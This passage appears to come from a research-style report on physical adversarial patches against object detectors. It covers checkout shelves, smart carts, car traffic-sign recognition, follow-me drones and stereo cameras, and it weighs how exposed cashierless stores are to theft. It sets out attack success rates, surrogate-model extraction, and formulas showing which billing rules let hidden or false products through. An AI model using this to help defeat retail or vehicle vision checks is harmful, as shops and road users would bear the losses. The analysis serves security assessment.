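In creating attacks, the detector drew a false box about as large as a real product when the patch lay on top of a product, but the box was limited to roughly the size of the patch when it lay on the background. Na and colleagues point out that a shop could look for boxes of the wrong size, so an attacker might need a patch as big as the product it imitates.

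Success rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the target product. In the digital tests, creating attacks succeeded 79% of the time for the easiest snack and 100% for the easiest fruit. The highest rates for altering attacks were 52.6% for a snack and 59.3% for a fruit. On the shelf, creating attacks never worked for some target products, but for three snacks and three fruits they worked well with most of the products tested.

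Both detectors tended to be vulnerable to the same target products. They have different designs but learned from the same photographs, so the cause probably lies in the products or the photographs. Na and colleagues suspect non-robust features, patterns that help a model tell classes apart but are easily disturbed and don't match what people see. If a few such patterns are enough to identify a snack, a patch can reproduce them without looking like the packet. They did not test this explanation.

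Because of these differences, the 10% average success rate for altering is a poor guide to the risk. A thief who wants a lower price needs a target product that is cheap and easy to imitate. If the shop sells one, the attack could succeed far more than 10% of the time. If the easy targets are all expensive, the attack would be useless for theft, although it could still cause wrong charges.

### Copying the detector through queries

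Na and colleagues also tested attacks made without access to YOLO v5's parameters, but only on digital images. In the simplest test, they made patches with Faster R-CNN and tried them on YOLO v5.

In the other test, the attacker first copied the target, a method that the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls model extraction. Na and colleagues gave the target product photographs, recorded the boxes and names it returned, and used them as labels to train a larger version of YOLO v5. They then used this copy to make patches.

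The table shows the best success rate for each method against the target.

| Patch | Hiding, snacks | Hiding, fruit | Creating, snacks | Creating, fruit | Altering, snacks | Altering, fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 33.6% | 39.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Made with Faster R-CNN | 50.3% | 55.7% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Made with the copy | 71.7% | 65.0% | 11.6% | 21.0% | 5.8% | 10.4% |

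Plain transfer was nearly useless for creating and altering. Its success rate was higher for hiding, but most of that came from noise, and the computed pattern added only about 16 or 17 percentage points. When patches were made with the copy, the pattern added 38 points on snacks and 26 on fruit. For the three easiest target products, these patches also succeeded 32.9% to 45.2% of the time at creating and 13.6% to 25.6% of the time at altering.

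The queries may have contributed little, since the copy and the target were both versions of YOLO v5. The target also made almost no mistakes on this kind of photograph, so its outputs must have been close to the labels a person would write. Training the copy on those outputs would therefore have offered little advantage over training it on ordinary labels. Training the same larger YOLO v5 on ordinary labels would show how much the queries added, but Na and colleagues report no such test.

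Copying the detector would be difficult in a shop in any case, because the attacker needs its bounding boxes for many photographs and a customer normally sees only a list of purchases. The 2026 survey also describes data-free extraction, in which the attacker generates artificial queries and refines them using the model's outputs. This method doesn't require suitable photographs, but the attacker still has to be able to query the model.

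### Expensive goods in a shopping cart

In a smart cart, the product moves past the camera as the customer puts it in. In *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) fitted a shopping cart with two webcams that sent images to a detector on a remote server. X-Detect is a defence against patches, and the team had to attack the cart to test it.

They trained detectors on 20 supermarket products, made 17 patches and recorded 1,700 videos of expensive products going into the cart with a patch attached. They counted an attack as successful if the detector still found the product, kept its box roughly the same and labeled it as a chosen product or as any product in a chosen group, such as cheap ones. This is an altering attack, but when any name in a group counts, it is easier than the one on the shelf.

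Lee and Kolter published one of the team's two methods in 2019. It repeats the signed gradient step that Kurakin and colleagues used, but lowers the detector's loss for the attacker's chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The team varied the patch's brightness and rotation during optimisation.

Hofman and colleagues made every patch with one Faster R-CNN detector and then tested the patches on other detectors, to represent attackers who know less about the target.

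| Attacker's knowledge | Target detector | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the detector used to make the patches | 80% |
| Grey-box | the same design, trained from other random seeds | 74% |
| Model-specific | Faster R-CNN with a different structure | 33% |
| Model-agnostic | other detectors, including YOLOv3 | 28% |

Success fell by only 6 percentage points when the target had the same design as the attacker's detector but different weights. A different design cut the remaining success by more than half. This supports the suspicion that Na's copied detector worked well mainly because it resembled the target. A thief who knew which detector a cart used, and trained another of the same design on similar photographs, might not need to query the cart.

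The 28% success rate against other detectors is far higher than the 1% that Na and colleagues found for altering by transfer, possibly because two of the three model-agnostic targets, Cascade R-CNN and Cascade RPN, build on the same two-stage approach as Faster R-CNN. The rate against the third, YOLOv3, could therefore be much lower than the average. The digital tests hint at this. In the preprint, patches succeeded in 52% of cases against two relatives of Faster R-CNN. In the journal version of the study, *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2024) added YOLOv8 to this test, and the average fell to 38%. If each detector counts equally and the earlier results didn't change, the success rate against YOLOv8 was only about 10%. However, the physical average stayed at 28% in the journal version, so the same may not be true of printed patches.

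The success rates also depend on preparation that a thief might not be able to do. The team printed the patches in several sizes and used the smallest that fooled the target when stuck on the expensive product. The 80% success rate therefore applies to patches that had already worked in a trial, and someone attacking an unfamiliar cart would have to guess the size.

Hofman and colleagues observed that the attack's success depended on the product's angle, how fast the customer inserted it and the patch's size, but they give no figures for these effects. Fast insertion probably blurs the pattern, and the optimisation they describe did not include motion blur. An attacker could move the product slowly or add blur to the optimisation, so retailers can't rely on this sensitivity to speed for protection.

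The study did not test ordinary stickers as a control. This matters less than in the Taobao and JD test, which counted any wrong answer as a success. On the shelf team's digital images, noise produced the chosen false name in at most 3.3% of cases. A random sticker would more easily produce any name from a group of cheap products than one chosen name, but this is unlikely to explain a success rate of 80%.

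### How do these tests differ from a working shop?

Neither the shelf nor the cart had a weight sensor, and no staff were there to notice a patterned square on a wine bottle. Na and colleagues did not try to make their patches look natural. Their shelf had only one camera, while the cart had two, but Hofman and colleagues don't report whether a patch had to work against both.

The shelf test also measured only the detector's output, not the resulting bill. How much a hidden product costs the shop depends on how the shop charges for goods. A system that bills customers for whatever disappears from a shelf might charge someone for a product that is still there but hidden from the detector.

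Both studies used detectors with a fixed list of products, but product recognition is moving away from this design. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that shops can't keep retraining a model with fixed classes, because new products and redesigned packets appear every day. It instead uses models such as CLIP to compare each photograph with a catalogue of written descriptions. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) compares cropped product photographs with catalogue pictures. Both systems pick the catalogue entry whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's.

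Such a system may still need a detector to find the product before cropping the photograph, so hiding attacks could work against it too. An altering attack would have no fixed class score to raise, so the patch would have to move the photograph's embedding closer to a cheap product's entry than to the true one. If the catalogue consists of text, a sticker with the cheap product's name might be enough, because written words easily mislead CLIP. If the shop built its system on a publicly available model, the attacker could also have a better surrogate than in either study.

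## Why can an attack fool a vision model but not the product that contains it?

The shelf and cart tests measured a detector's output, but a working product also has to determine what to do with that output. It may combine several frames, store and reuse earlier detections, or check one sensor against another, and any of these steps can cancel an error or make it last. The deployment gap is the difference between an attack's success against the model alone and its success against the complete product.

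The best evidence on this gap comes from cars that read traffic signs. These cars display the signs they recognise on the dashboard, so researchers can test the whole system without access to its software. In a test of four production car models, published attacks worked in only 2 of 30 cases. But some other attacks have fooled production cars on nearly every pass.

### Three published attacks on four cars

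*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested three attacks from earlier papers, including both hiding and creating attacks, on four car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations succeeded (6.67%), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Yet an attack that did work could succeed 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular car.

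If the combinations were a random sample, a result of 2 in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 22%, which is still far below 51.6%. But each car and each attack appears several times, so the sample isn't random and the true uncertainty is larger.

The two percentages also count different things. The original papers mainly counted misread images, often with a model the attackers could inspect, whereas the 2024 study counted attacks on complete cars whose models were unknown. Some of the drop is therefore probably ordinary transfer failure, as in the shopping-cart test, which had no other processing to get past. Separating transfer failure from the effect of the car's other processing would require extracting the sign-recognition model from a car, attacking it alone and then attacking the whole car with the same pattern.

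### What the car remembers

The 2024 study identified one feature of commercial systems, which it calls spatial memorisation, that could weaken attacks. Once the car recognises a sign, it remembers the sign until it has passed the place where the sign applies, even if the camera no longer sees it. This helps in normal driving because a lorry may briefly block a stop sign, and the sign often leaves the camera's view before the car reaches the stop line.

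A tester can check for this kind of memory using only the dashboard. The tester shows the car a sign, waits for the symbol to appear and takes the sign away. If the symbol stays, the car is relying on something other than the current image. The tester can then keep the car still to find out whether the memory is spatial or based on a timer, because a timer would run out while a spatial memory would last until the car moved on.

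A car with this kind of memory needs to read a sign correctly only once. A hiding attack therefore has to work for the whole approach, starting when the sign first becomes legible, while a creating attack has to work only once.

### How repeated looks change the odds

The study's system-level metrics express this difference in numbers. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments. A hiding attack must succeed at all of them, so its chance of fooling the car is

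p × p × … × p = pⁿ

A creating attack fails only if it fails every time. Each failure has probability 1 − p, so its chance of fooling the car is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time fools the car in 12% of approaches, while a creating attack that works 10% of the time fools it in 88%. At the same per-moment success rate p, hiding is never easier than creating in such a system. Tests on isolated models can suggest the opposite, as on the snack shelf, where hiding had the highest success rate of the three attacks.

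If the success rate changes with distance, pⁿ becomes the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, and a single low value is enough to ruin a hiding attack. The loss of fine detail at long range is therefore especially harmful to the attack. The car may detect a large red octagon from too far away for its camera to resolve the pattern on it, and it then has the sign in memory before the attack starts to work.

Altering is harder still. If a is the probability that the car reads the true sign at a given moment and b the probability that it reads the attacker's chosen sign, the attack needs no true readings and at least one false one:

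(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ

If a is 30%, b is 10% and there are ten moments, the result is about 2%. The formula assumes that a single true reading defeats the attack, which wouldn't be true of a car where a later reading can replace an earlier one.

### The same sums at a checkout

The same reasoning applies to a checkout camera. On the snack shelf, printed patches hid a product in 69.1% of frames. If a camera takes ten independent frames of each item and the till bills any item detected in at least one, the product goes unbilled only if the patch hides it in all ten. The probability of that is 0.691¹⁰, or about 2.5%.

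A cautious shop might require more detections before it charges anyone. If k is the number of detections it requires, the product escapes whenever the detector finds it fewer than k times, which has the probability

Σ C(10, j) · 0.309ʲ · 0.691¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of ten. The table also shows the chance that a false product reaches the bill, using the 24.0% of frames in which printed creating patches worked on the same shelf.

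| Detections required, out of ten | Hidden product escapes | False product is billed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 94% |
| 2 | 14% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | 20% |
| 6 | 95% | 1.6% |

The rule that makes it hardest to hide an object makes it easiest to create a false one, and vice versa. The last row is a majority vote, the safeguard that Lu and colleagues suggested for cars. A majority vote protects a system from an attack that fails in most frames, but it strengthens an attack that succeeds in most frames, here raising the thief's chances from 69% to 95%.

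Real frames are not independent, however, so a patch that works in one frame from a fixed camera will probably work in the next. If all ten frames were identical, the product would escape 69.1% of the time under any rule.

Differences between products have a similar effect. Suppose a patch hides a product in 99% of frames for half of a shop's products and in 39.2% for the other half, which also averages 69.1%. Under the one-detection rule, the first half would escape detection about 90% of the time and the second half almost never, for an average of 45% instead of 2.5%. To predict losses, the shop would therefore need to know how the failures cluster by product, by patch position and over time, as well as the average success rate per frame.

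A car approaching a sign gets more varied views than a fixed shelf camera, because the sign grows and shifts in the picture. The car's successive readings are probably less alike, so the simple formulas may fit cars better than shelf cameras.

### Memory does not explain which cars were fooled

Spatial memorisation does not appear to be the main reason that attacks failed in the 2024 study. One car resisted every attack without it, and another was fooled despite having it.

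Memory may have stopped some attacks on the cars that had it, but the car without it must have had some other protection, perhaps only a model that the patterns rarely misled. Memory also can't stop a hiding attack that works at every distance, since pⁿ is 1 when p is 1. Against a creating attack, memory helps the attacker. The study did not establish why the results differed between cars.

One possible reason is that the product's camera doesn't record the attack pattern. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with a moving display that shows patterns in near-infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras can. They report high success rates against 12 models at up to 20 m. They also propose a filter that blocks near-infrared light. A car whose camera already had such a filter might not record the pattern, whatever model it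 ran.

Later stages of a driving system can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. For example, a tracker may keep estimating an object's position through several frames in which the detector misses it.

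### Altered speed limits on a test track

The results from the four cars contrast with an older experiment. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first physical adversarial attack on a commercial recognition system. They made altered speed-limit signs and drove a production car past them on a test range in the Negev desert. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and the successful ones worked on almost every lap.

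The team had no access to the car's model, so it trained its own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and used expectation over transformation, randomly changing the angle, size and brightness at every step. It restricted the perturbation to shades of grey so that it could pass for wear or sun damage.

Before the experiment, the team guessed that fewer than 5% of its patterns would transfer to the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked would have been expensive, so the team first screened about 1,500 candidates on a television. It photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m away at angles of up to 45 degrees and ran the photographs through a classifier that had not been used to design the signs. Each candidate's score was the share of views in which this classifier misread the altered sign, counting only the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly.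 About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the team chose by hand which of these to print.

The 40% rate therefore applies only to signs that had already passed a strict selection. It is a poor estimate of how often an arbitrary pattern fools a car, but a fair guide to what a patient attacker can achieve. If only 5% of patterns worked, independently of one another, an attacker who tried 59 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. The same reasoning applies to the 2 successes in 30, because an attacker who buys or rents the victim's model of car can look for the combination that works and use only that one.

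How Morgulis and colleagues counted successes also affects the figure. The car sometimes ignored an altered sign. They counted this as a failed attack because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response, but it would have been a success for an attacker who wanted to hide the speed limit. Some signs froze the recognition system for about a minute, which the team counted as a success although it had not designed the signs to do this. A test on the model alone could not have revealed this fault, because an isolated classifier always returns an answer.

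The experiment used one car, which the paper does not name, and the technology has changed since 2019. The attacker also replaced the entire sign, which gives more control than adding a sticker.

### False signs that look like street art

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an even higher success rate for DiffSign, a creating attack, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. DiffSign produces pictures that look like graffiti or a logo to people but that a car's recognition system detects as a traffic sign. It succeeded in 97% of runs on the systems of two leading car brands.

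DiffSign guides a diffusion model with a written description. The description of a stop sign might include "with a ghost paint on it". At each round, the program places the picture in a street scene, runs a detector on it and adjusts the starting noise to reduce

L = L_s + λ · L_d

The detection loss is

L_d = average of max(0, T − c)², over the k boxes that best overlap the picture

where c is a box's score for the attacker's chosen sign and T is the detector's threshold. The loss reaches zero once every one of these boxes would count as the sign. The similarity loss L_s is 1 minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of the ghost part of the description. It keeps the program from taking the easy route of writing "STOP" on the picture. Without it, the digital success rate hardly changed, but the pictures often contained the word.

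The pictures fooled detectors they weren't designed for much more often than those of earlier methods did. Ma and colleagues optimised theirs against YOLO v5 and tested them on eight detectors in digital scenes, where they succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. A 2019 attack called SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLO v3, the detector it was designed against, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on the other seven. An attack like SIB could therefore do very well in its own paper's tests but fail on most cars because they use different detectors, even if their systems had no memory.

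For the road test, the team drove each car past a 60 cm poster ten times per scenario, with the poster in front of the car or to one side. One poster imitated a 5 km/h limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. An experimenter in the back seat watched the display. Between runs, the team drove the car away until the sign was cleared from its memory, as the 2024 study recommends, so that a symbol left over from one run would not count as a success in the next. The paper does not list results for each scenario, but 29 successes in 30 runs would give 97%.

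| Test | Goal | Signs | Cars | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* | hiding and creating | stop, speed limit | four | the car missed a real sign or showed a false one | 2 of 30 combinations |
| Morgulis and colleagues | altering | speed limit | one | the car reported the chosen limit or froze | about 40% of the printed signs |
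| Ma and colleagues | creating | 5 km/h, children crossing | two | the false sign appeared on the display | 97% of runs |

These percentages can't be compared directly because they have different units (combinations, signs and runs). A creating attack also has an advantage because it needs only one recognition in a whole pass. By the formula above, a poster that worked 30% of the time at each of ten independent moments would succeed in 97% of passes. Ma and colleagues rely on the same effect when they argue that their false stop sign could still fool a car with memory every time at night, although an isolated detector recognized it in only 47.8% of frames.

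Their poster's per-frame success rate was probably well above 30%, since the 5 km/h version fooled YOLO v5 in more than 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The success rate on the road was therefore probably high because the attack was stronger and its goal was easier. The cars may also have been easier to fool. Ma and colleagues did not name the cars' brands or test any earlier attack on the same cars, and they acknowledge that the two systems they tested may not represent others. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so they knew what had defeated the earlier attacks.

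It is also debatable how much these posters differ from real signs. To make the 5 km/h version, the team started from a picture of the real sign and replaced the number with another image, such as a robot. When the program started from noise instead, the digital success rate fell from 82.5% to 14.6%. Detectors seem to rely more on a sign's shape and colour, and people more on its text. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an unaltered one. Optimisation clearly mattered for YOLO v5, because pictures made without the detection loss succeeded less than 1% of the time. But the team did not test the cars with an unoptimised look-alike, such as a red ring around a cartoon, and the cars might have accepted that too.

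### Does the car act on the false sign?

All three road tests recorded what the car recognised. They don't show that a car braked or sped up in response. Many cars only display the recognised sign to the driver, who can tell that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is wrong.

Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether false stop signs would make a vehicle stop. The vehicle approached a sign ten times for each attack, stopping every time for DiffSign and never for the three earlier attacks. One of those three, which included the word "STOP", had succeeded 45.8% of the time on average across the eight detectors. This suggests that one recognition was not enough to make the vehicle stop, because otherwise an attack that strong should have worked on nearly every approach.

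The team attributes this to distance. In recordings from a real road, SIB fooled YOLO v3 only within about 15 m, while DiffSign worked from 30 m. A vehicle that recognises a sign too late has no time to react to it. For a creating attack, success at long range may therefore matter more than average success over the whole approach, even though one early recognition is enough to put the sign on the dashboard.

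### Drones that follow an umbrella

Some products act on what they see without waiting for a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow and film someone. They used an umbrella with a printed pattern meant to make the drone fly close enough for a person to catch it or knock it down. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2026.

The drone keeps its distance Z from the person by holding the tracker's box at a constant size. If the umbrella makes the box shrink to a fraction r of its proper size, the drone flies forward until the box has grown back, which by the pinhole rule happens at

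Z′ = r · Z

If the pattern shrinks the box to half its proper size, the drone moves in to half the distance. It then gets a better view of the pattern, and this may shrink the box further.

The team tested its umbrellas on three consumer drones, with ten flights each. It had designed each pattern using an open tracking model, without access to the drones' software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net gun) | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
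|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Tests on isolated models would not have predicted these results. When the team moved its patterns from one open model to another, the pattern that fooled all three drones transferred best, but it averaged only 18.2% on a strict measure that gives partial credit when the box shrinks partway. On the drones, the control systems responded to a modest error in the box by moving the drone, and the next image was taken from the new position. An attack can therefore work better against a product that acts on its own errors than against the model alone.

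The other umbrellas failed, which shows that a conspicuous pattern was not enough. The successful one contained a shape like a standing person, and the tracker seems to have locked onto that smaller figure.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashing because it checks its tracking more carefully than the two lighter drones. But it also started much farther away. A flight counted as a crash if the drone came within half a metre. For that to happen, the box had to shrink to about 4% of its proper size if the drone started 12 m away, but only to 25% if it started 2 m away. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and zero crashes in ten flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%.

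The team also reports 100% success in bringing its own drone within 9 m when the team knew the tracking model. However, a person carried this drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the box regained its original size, and several starting distances were already less than 9 m. The crash results from this set-up are more informative, because they rose from 0% to 100% when the team designed the pattern to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached. UC Irvine, where the team works, says the researchers have told the manufacturers about the vulnerabilities.

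### When products share the same weakness

A flaw in the measurement method itself should affect more products than an attack fitted to one model. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes such a flaw in stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two lenses side by side. The calculation is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the shift of an object between the two images. To find d, the system has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other. On a pattern of identical stripes, it can match the wrong stripe.

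For example, with f at 1,000 and the lenses 12 cm apart, an object 10 m away shifts by 12 pixels. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a match that is off by one stripe gives a shift of 16 or 8 pixels, so the calculated distance is 7.5 or 15 m.

The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, the system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be close enough to trigger a response such as braking. They ran the physical tests with a real vehicle at the university's own facility, so the result does not show how a particular production car would respond. A car that also had radar might detect that its radar measured a different distance. An ordinary fence with regular bars can cause the same error without an attacker.

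## How exposed are working shops?

The test shelf relied on one camera's view of one packet. Working shops usually have more evidence of what a product is, such as a barcode, a radio tag, a scale, several cameras or a record of where each product belongs. A patch has to get past whichever of these the shop uses. But some operators are dropping weight sensors to save money, which leaves fewer independent checks on their cameras.

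### The end of Amazon Go

Amazon's Just Walk Out, the best-known cashierless system, launched in 2018 in the company's own Go shops, where customers took what they wanted and left without paying at a till. In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close its Go shops and Fresh supermarkets because it had not found a business model that worked on a large scale. The two chains had 72 stores in total. Fortune (2026) reported 15 Go and 57 Fresh stores, while American Banker's *Amazon changes course on its checkout-free tech* reported 14 and 58.

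The shops have closed, but the technology is still in use. By January 2026, more than 360 locations run by other companies used it, including stadiums, hospitals and campuses in five countries. About 150 of them had started using it in 2025. Amazon also uses it in the break rooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses. New sites are still opening, including one at a technical college in Washington state that 365 Retail Markets (2026) announced in September 2026.

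Supermarkets have proved harder. In 2024, Amazon removed Just Walk Out from most of its Fresh stores and replaced it with Dash Cart, a shopping cart with its own sensors. Amazon (2024) said it made the change because people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see a running total.

### How a cashierless store works out the bill

A Just Walk Out customer presents a card or other means of payment at the entrance or exit. The system gives each shopper a temporary code, detects when a hand touches a product on a shelf and adds it to that shopper's virtual basket. It removes the product if the shopper puts it back. Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* lists four inputs: overhead cameras, a three-dimensional map of the store, the product catalogue, and weight sensors for items small enough to hide in a palm.

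This system is harder to fool than a detector that only identifies products by appearance. Even if a patch hides the product, the system may still detect a hand taking something from a known shelf. If the map lists only one product there, the system could identify it without recognising the packaging. Amazon doesn't publish how it combines these clues, so it is unclear how much protection they give.

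Timing is another obstacle. If a thief sticks a patch on a packet after picking it up, the system may already have added the product to the basket. The thief would have to attach the patch on an earlier visit or in view of the cameras.

Weight sensors can expose a false name. A simple check would accept the camera's answer, product j, only if

|Δw − w_j| ≤ τ

where Δw is the weight that has left the shelf, w_j is the catalogue weight of product j, and τ is the tolerance. If a patch made a 90 g chocolate bar look like a 15 g packet of gum, the weights would differ by 75 g and the check would fail. The thief would need a false name that belongs to a cheap product of nearly the same weight. Amazon's actual rule may be more complicated.

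Amazon describes these sensors as an aid for small items, so weight checks may protect a bottle of wine less than a packet of gum. But the bottle is easier to see. Zippin, a competitor, says the main limit on camera-only recognition is occlusion, when a hand or another object blocks the view, and that products larger than a hand usually remain partly visible from some angle. A patch on a bottle might therefore have to mislead several cameras.

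Clothes are hard for cameras to track because they fold and drape, so Amazon uses walk-through lanes for them that read a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag on each item. The exit gates close if the lane detects an unpaid item. A printed pattern has no effect on a radio tag, so a thief would have to remove the tag or block its signal.

### Did Amazon abandon weight sensors in 2023?

Na and colleagues write that Amazon replaced its depth cameras and weight sensors with colour cameras in 2023, but they cite no source for this.

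Amazon's statements contradict the claim about weight sensors. An undated Amazon article, apparently from 2023 because it places a September 2022 store opening "last year", describes shelf sensors that detect when someone picks up chewing gum or lipstick. Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) lists weight sensors among the inputs to its next model, and GeekWire reported the same that year. Amazon also called the sensors crucial when describing how it tested that model. The claim about depth cameras is harder to check because the 2023 article refers only to "specialized cameras".

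Amazon has since moved in the direction Na and colleagues described. *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* presents a newer Amazon model that uses only cameras and, according to the company, is at least as accurate as the version with weight sensors. Amazon gives no error rates and doesn't say how many shops use the new model.

The new model compresses video from all the cameras into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. For simple purchases, the language model directly predicts which items the shopper took, how many, where and when. For difficult ones, such as several small items that look alike, it switches to a slower mode that lets it zoom in, follow an object or search earlier footage.

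A patched packet might trigger this closer look, and another camera angle might then reveal the product. But an attacker would try to design a patch that produces a confident wrong answer, which might not trigger the closer look. Amazon's article doesn't explain how the model identifies difficult cases, and it reports no tests with deliberately altered packaging.

Other companies already sell systems without weight sensors. AiFi's *Navigating the Future of Retail* (2024) advertises leaving them out as a way to lower costs. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Marvellous March for AI and computer vision technology powered autonomous stores specialist* reports that AiFi has six camera-only shops at Inter Miami's football stadium. Zippin offers both camera-only stands and full stores with cameras and shelf sensors, according to *Zippin's Proven Track Record* by its chief executive, Motukuri (2025).

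### Carts, self-checkouts and camera tills

Dash Cart depends less on recognising packages. Amazon says the newest version has a scanner, cameras, weight sensors and a produce scale. It was in use at three Whole Foods stores in January 2026, and Amazon planned to bring it to dozens more by year's end.

The shopper scans goods as they go into the cart, while the cameras and weight sensors help identify what goes in or comes out. A patch beside a barcode doesn't change the barcode. If a thief skipped the scan and used a patch to hide the product from the cameras, the cart could still register the extra weight.

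Loose fruit and vegetables are more exposed because they often have no barcode. A scale measures how much is there, not what it is, and the price is

price = weight × price per kilogram

If a camera misidentified half a kilogram of cherries at $10 per kilogram as apples at $3, the bill would be $1.50 instead of $5, even with a perfect scale. Amazon says that the scale, cameras and other sensors work together to get the price right, but doesn't say what happens if their readings conflict.

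Self-checkouts that recognise produce have the same weakness. Typically, the camera suggests a few products and the customer chooses one on the screen. A dishonest customer can choose the wrong one, so an adversarial patch would add little.

Camera tills for unpackaged food, such as those in canteens and bakeries, may have no barcode or tag to check, and weight can't reliably distinguish two pastries of similar size. A vision error could therefore produce a wrong price unless a cashier or the customer corrects it. But an attacker would have to put a printed pattern on or beside the food, often in front of staff.

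The table summarises the commercial systems.

| System | Main way of identifying goods | Weight sensors or RFID | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Walk Out, camera stores | overhead cameras, store map and catalogue | weight sensors for small items, none with the newest model | when the AI system requests it |
| Just Walk Out, RFID lanes | radio tags | a tag on every item | not described |
| Dash Cart | scanner and cameras | weight sensors and a produce scale | not described |
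| AiFi | cameras | none | the shop can audit orders and receipts |
| Zippin, full store | cameras and shelf sensors | type of shelf sensor not specified | not described |
| Zippin, camera-only stand | cameras | none | not described |

### When does a person check the receipt?

In 2024, responding to reports that people watched shoppers remotely to produce their receipts, Amazon said its staff labelled data to improve the models and did not watch live video to generate bills. In January 2026, it told American Banker that people also help ensure receipts are accurate in some cases that the AI system refers to them. The two statements are compatible if reviewers use recordings.

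The amount of human review has been disputed. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by The Information that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed review in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon says the share has since fallen.

The review rate matters because a reviewer would probably notice a strange printed square on a packet if the footage was clear enough. At 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, people would have checked most patched purchases even if the patch had no effect on the system's confidence. At the target rate, they would check only 2% to 5%, unless the patch made the system uncertain. AiFi lets shop operators audit orders and receipts "if necessary", but a shop that audits only after a complaint is unlikely to catch an undercharged customer.

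### Is a patch worth a thief's trouble?

A thief who prepares a patch and uses it n times can expect to gain

n · (s · v − q · L) − C

where s is the chance that the patch works, v is the value of the goods, q is the chance of being caught on each attempt, L is the cost of being caught, and C is the cost of preparing the patch. That cost includes finding a surrogate model, printing test versions and trying them out.

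Each theft is likely to be small in shops that use these systems. Just Walk Out processed 36.7 million items in 17.7 million shopping trips in the year before January 2026, or about two items per trip, and many of its shops sell snacks and drinks. Suppose a patch costs $300 in materials and time to prepare, and works half the time on a $6 item. A thief who was never caught would need 100 attempts to break even. With a 2% chance of being caught each time and a $200 penalty, the expected penalty of $4 per attempt would exceed the expected gain of $3, so each further attempt would increase the expected loss.

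Ordinary theft needs almost no preparation. At a self-checkout, a thief can leave an item unscanned or cover its barcode with one from a cheaper product. Swapping barcodes wouldn't work in a shop that doesn't scan them, but a thief there could try to hide a small item in a hand or behind another shopper. A patch is useful to a thief only if it is less likely to be noticed than these methods or if it works on goods they can't be used to steal.

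A cashierless shop may also make repeated theft risky because it links each visit to a payment method. If stock keeps disappearing after visits with the same card, the shop has a lead that it wouldn't have with an anonymous shoplifter.

Amazon says that shopper theft caused average inventory losses of less than 1% in Just Walk Out stores between June 2024 and May 2025. If that is accurate, average losses from theft with patches were also below 1%, since shopper theft includes it. But the figure covers only stores that followed Amazon's operating requirements, and it is weak evidence of what losses would be if effective patches became easy to obtain.

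Amazon also says that theft at the University of California, San Diego, fell by 83% with Just Walk Out, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Brings Just Walk Out Tech to Pop-Up Stores* (2026). Gates and identification at the entrance could explain much of such a drop, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the cameras are. Both figures come from Amazon, which sells the system. A fair comparison with self-checkout would need independent measurements of losses in similar shops that separate theft from honest scanning errors.

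### Why would a lack of reported attacks prove little?

The attacks on Taobao and JD, on the snack shelf and on the shopping cart were all experiments, so they don't show that thieves use patches. Na and colleagues say there are few studies of AI security in unstaffed shops.

A lack of reported thefts would be only weak evidence that they don't happen. After a successful hiding attack, the receipt looks normal but omits an item. The shop may notice the loss weeks later, when it counts its stock, and attribute it to shoplifting, damage or a delivery error. Even a shop that found the patch might keep quiet to avoid encouraging others.

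If r is the share of patch thefts that shops both recognise and make public, and the thefts are independent, the chance of seeing no reports after N thefts is

(1 − r)ᴺ

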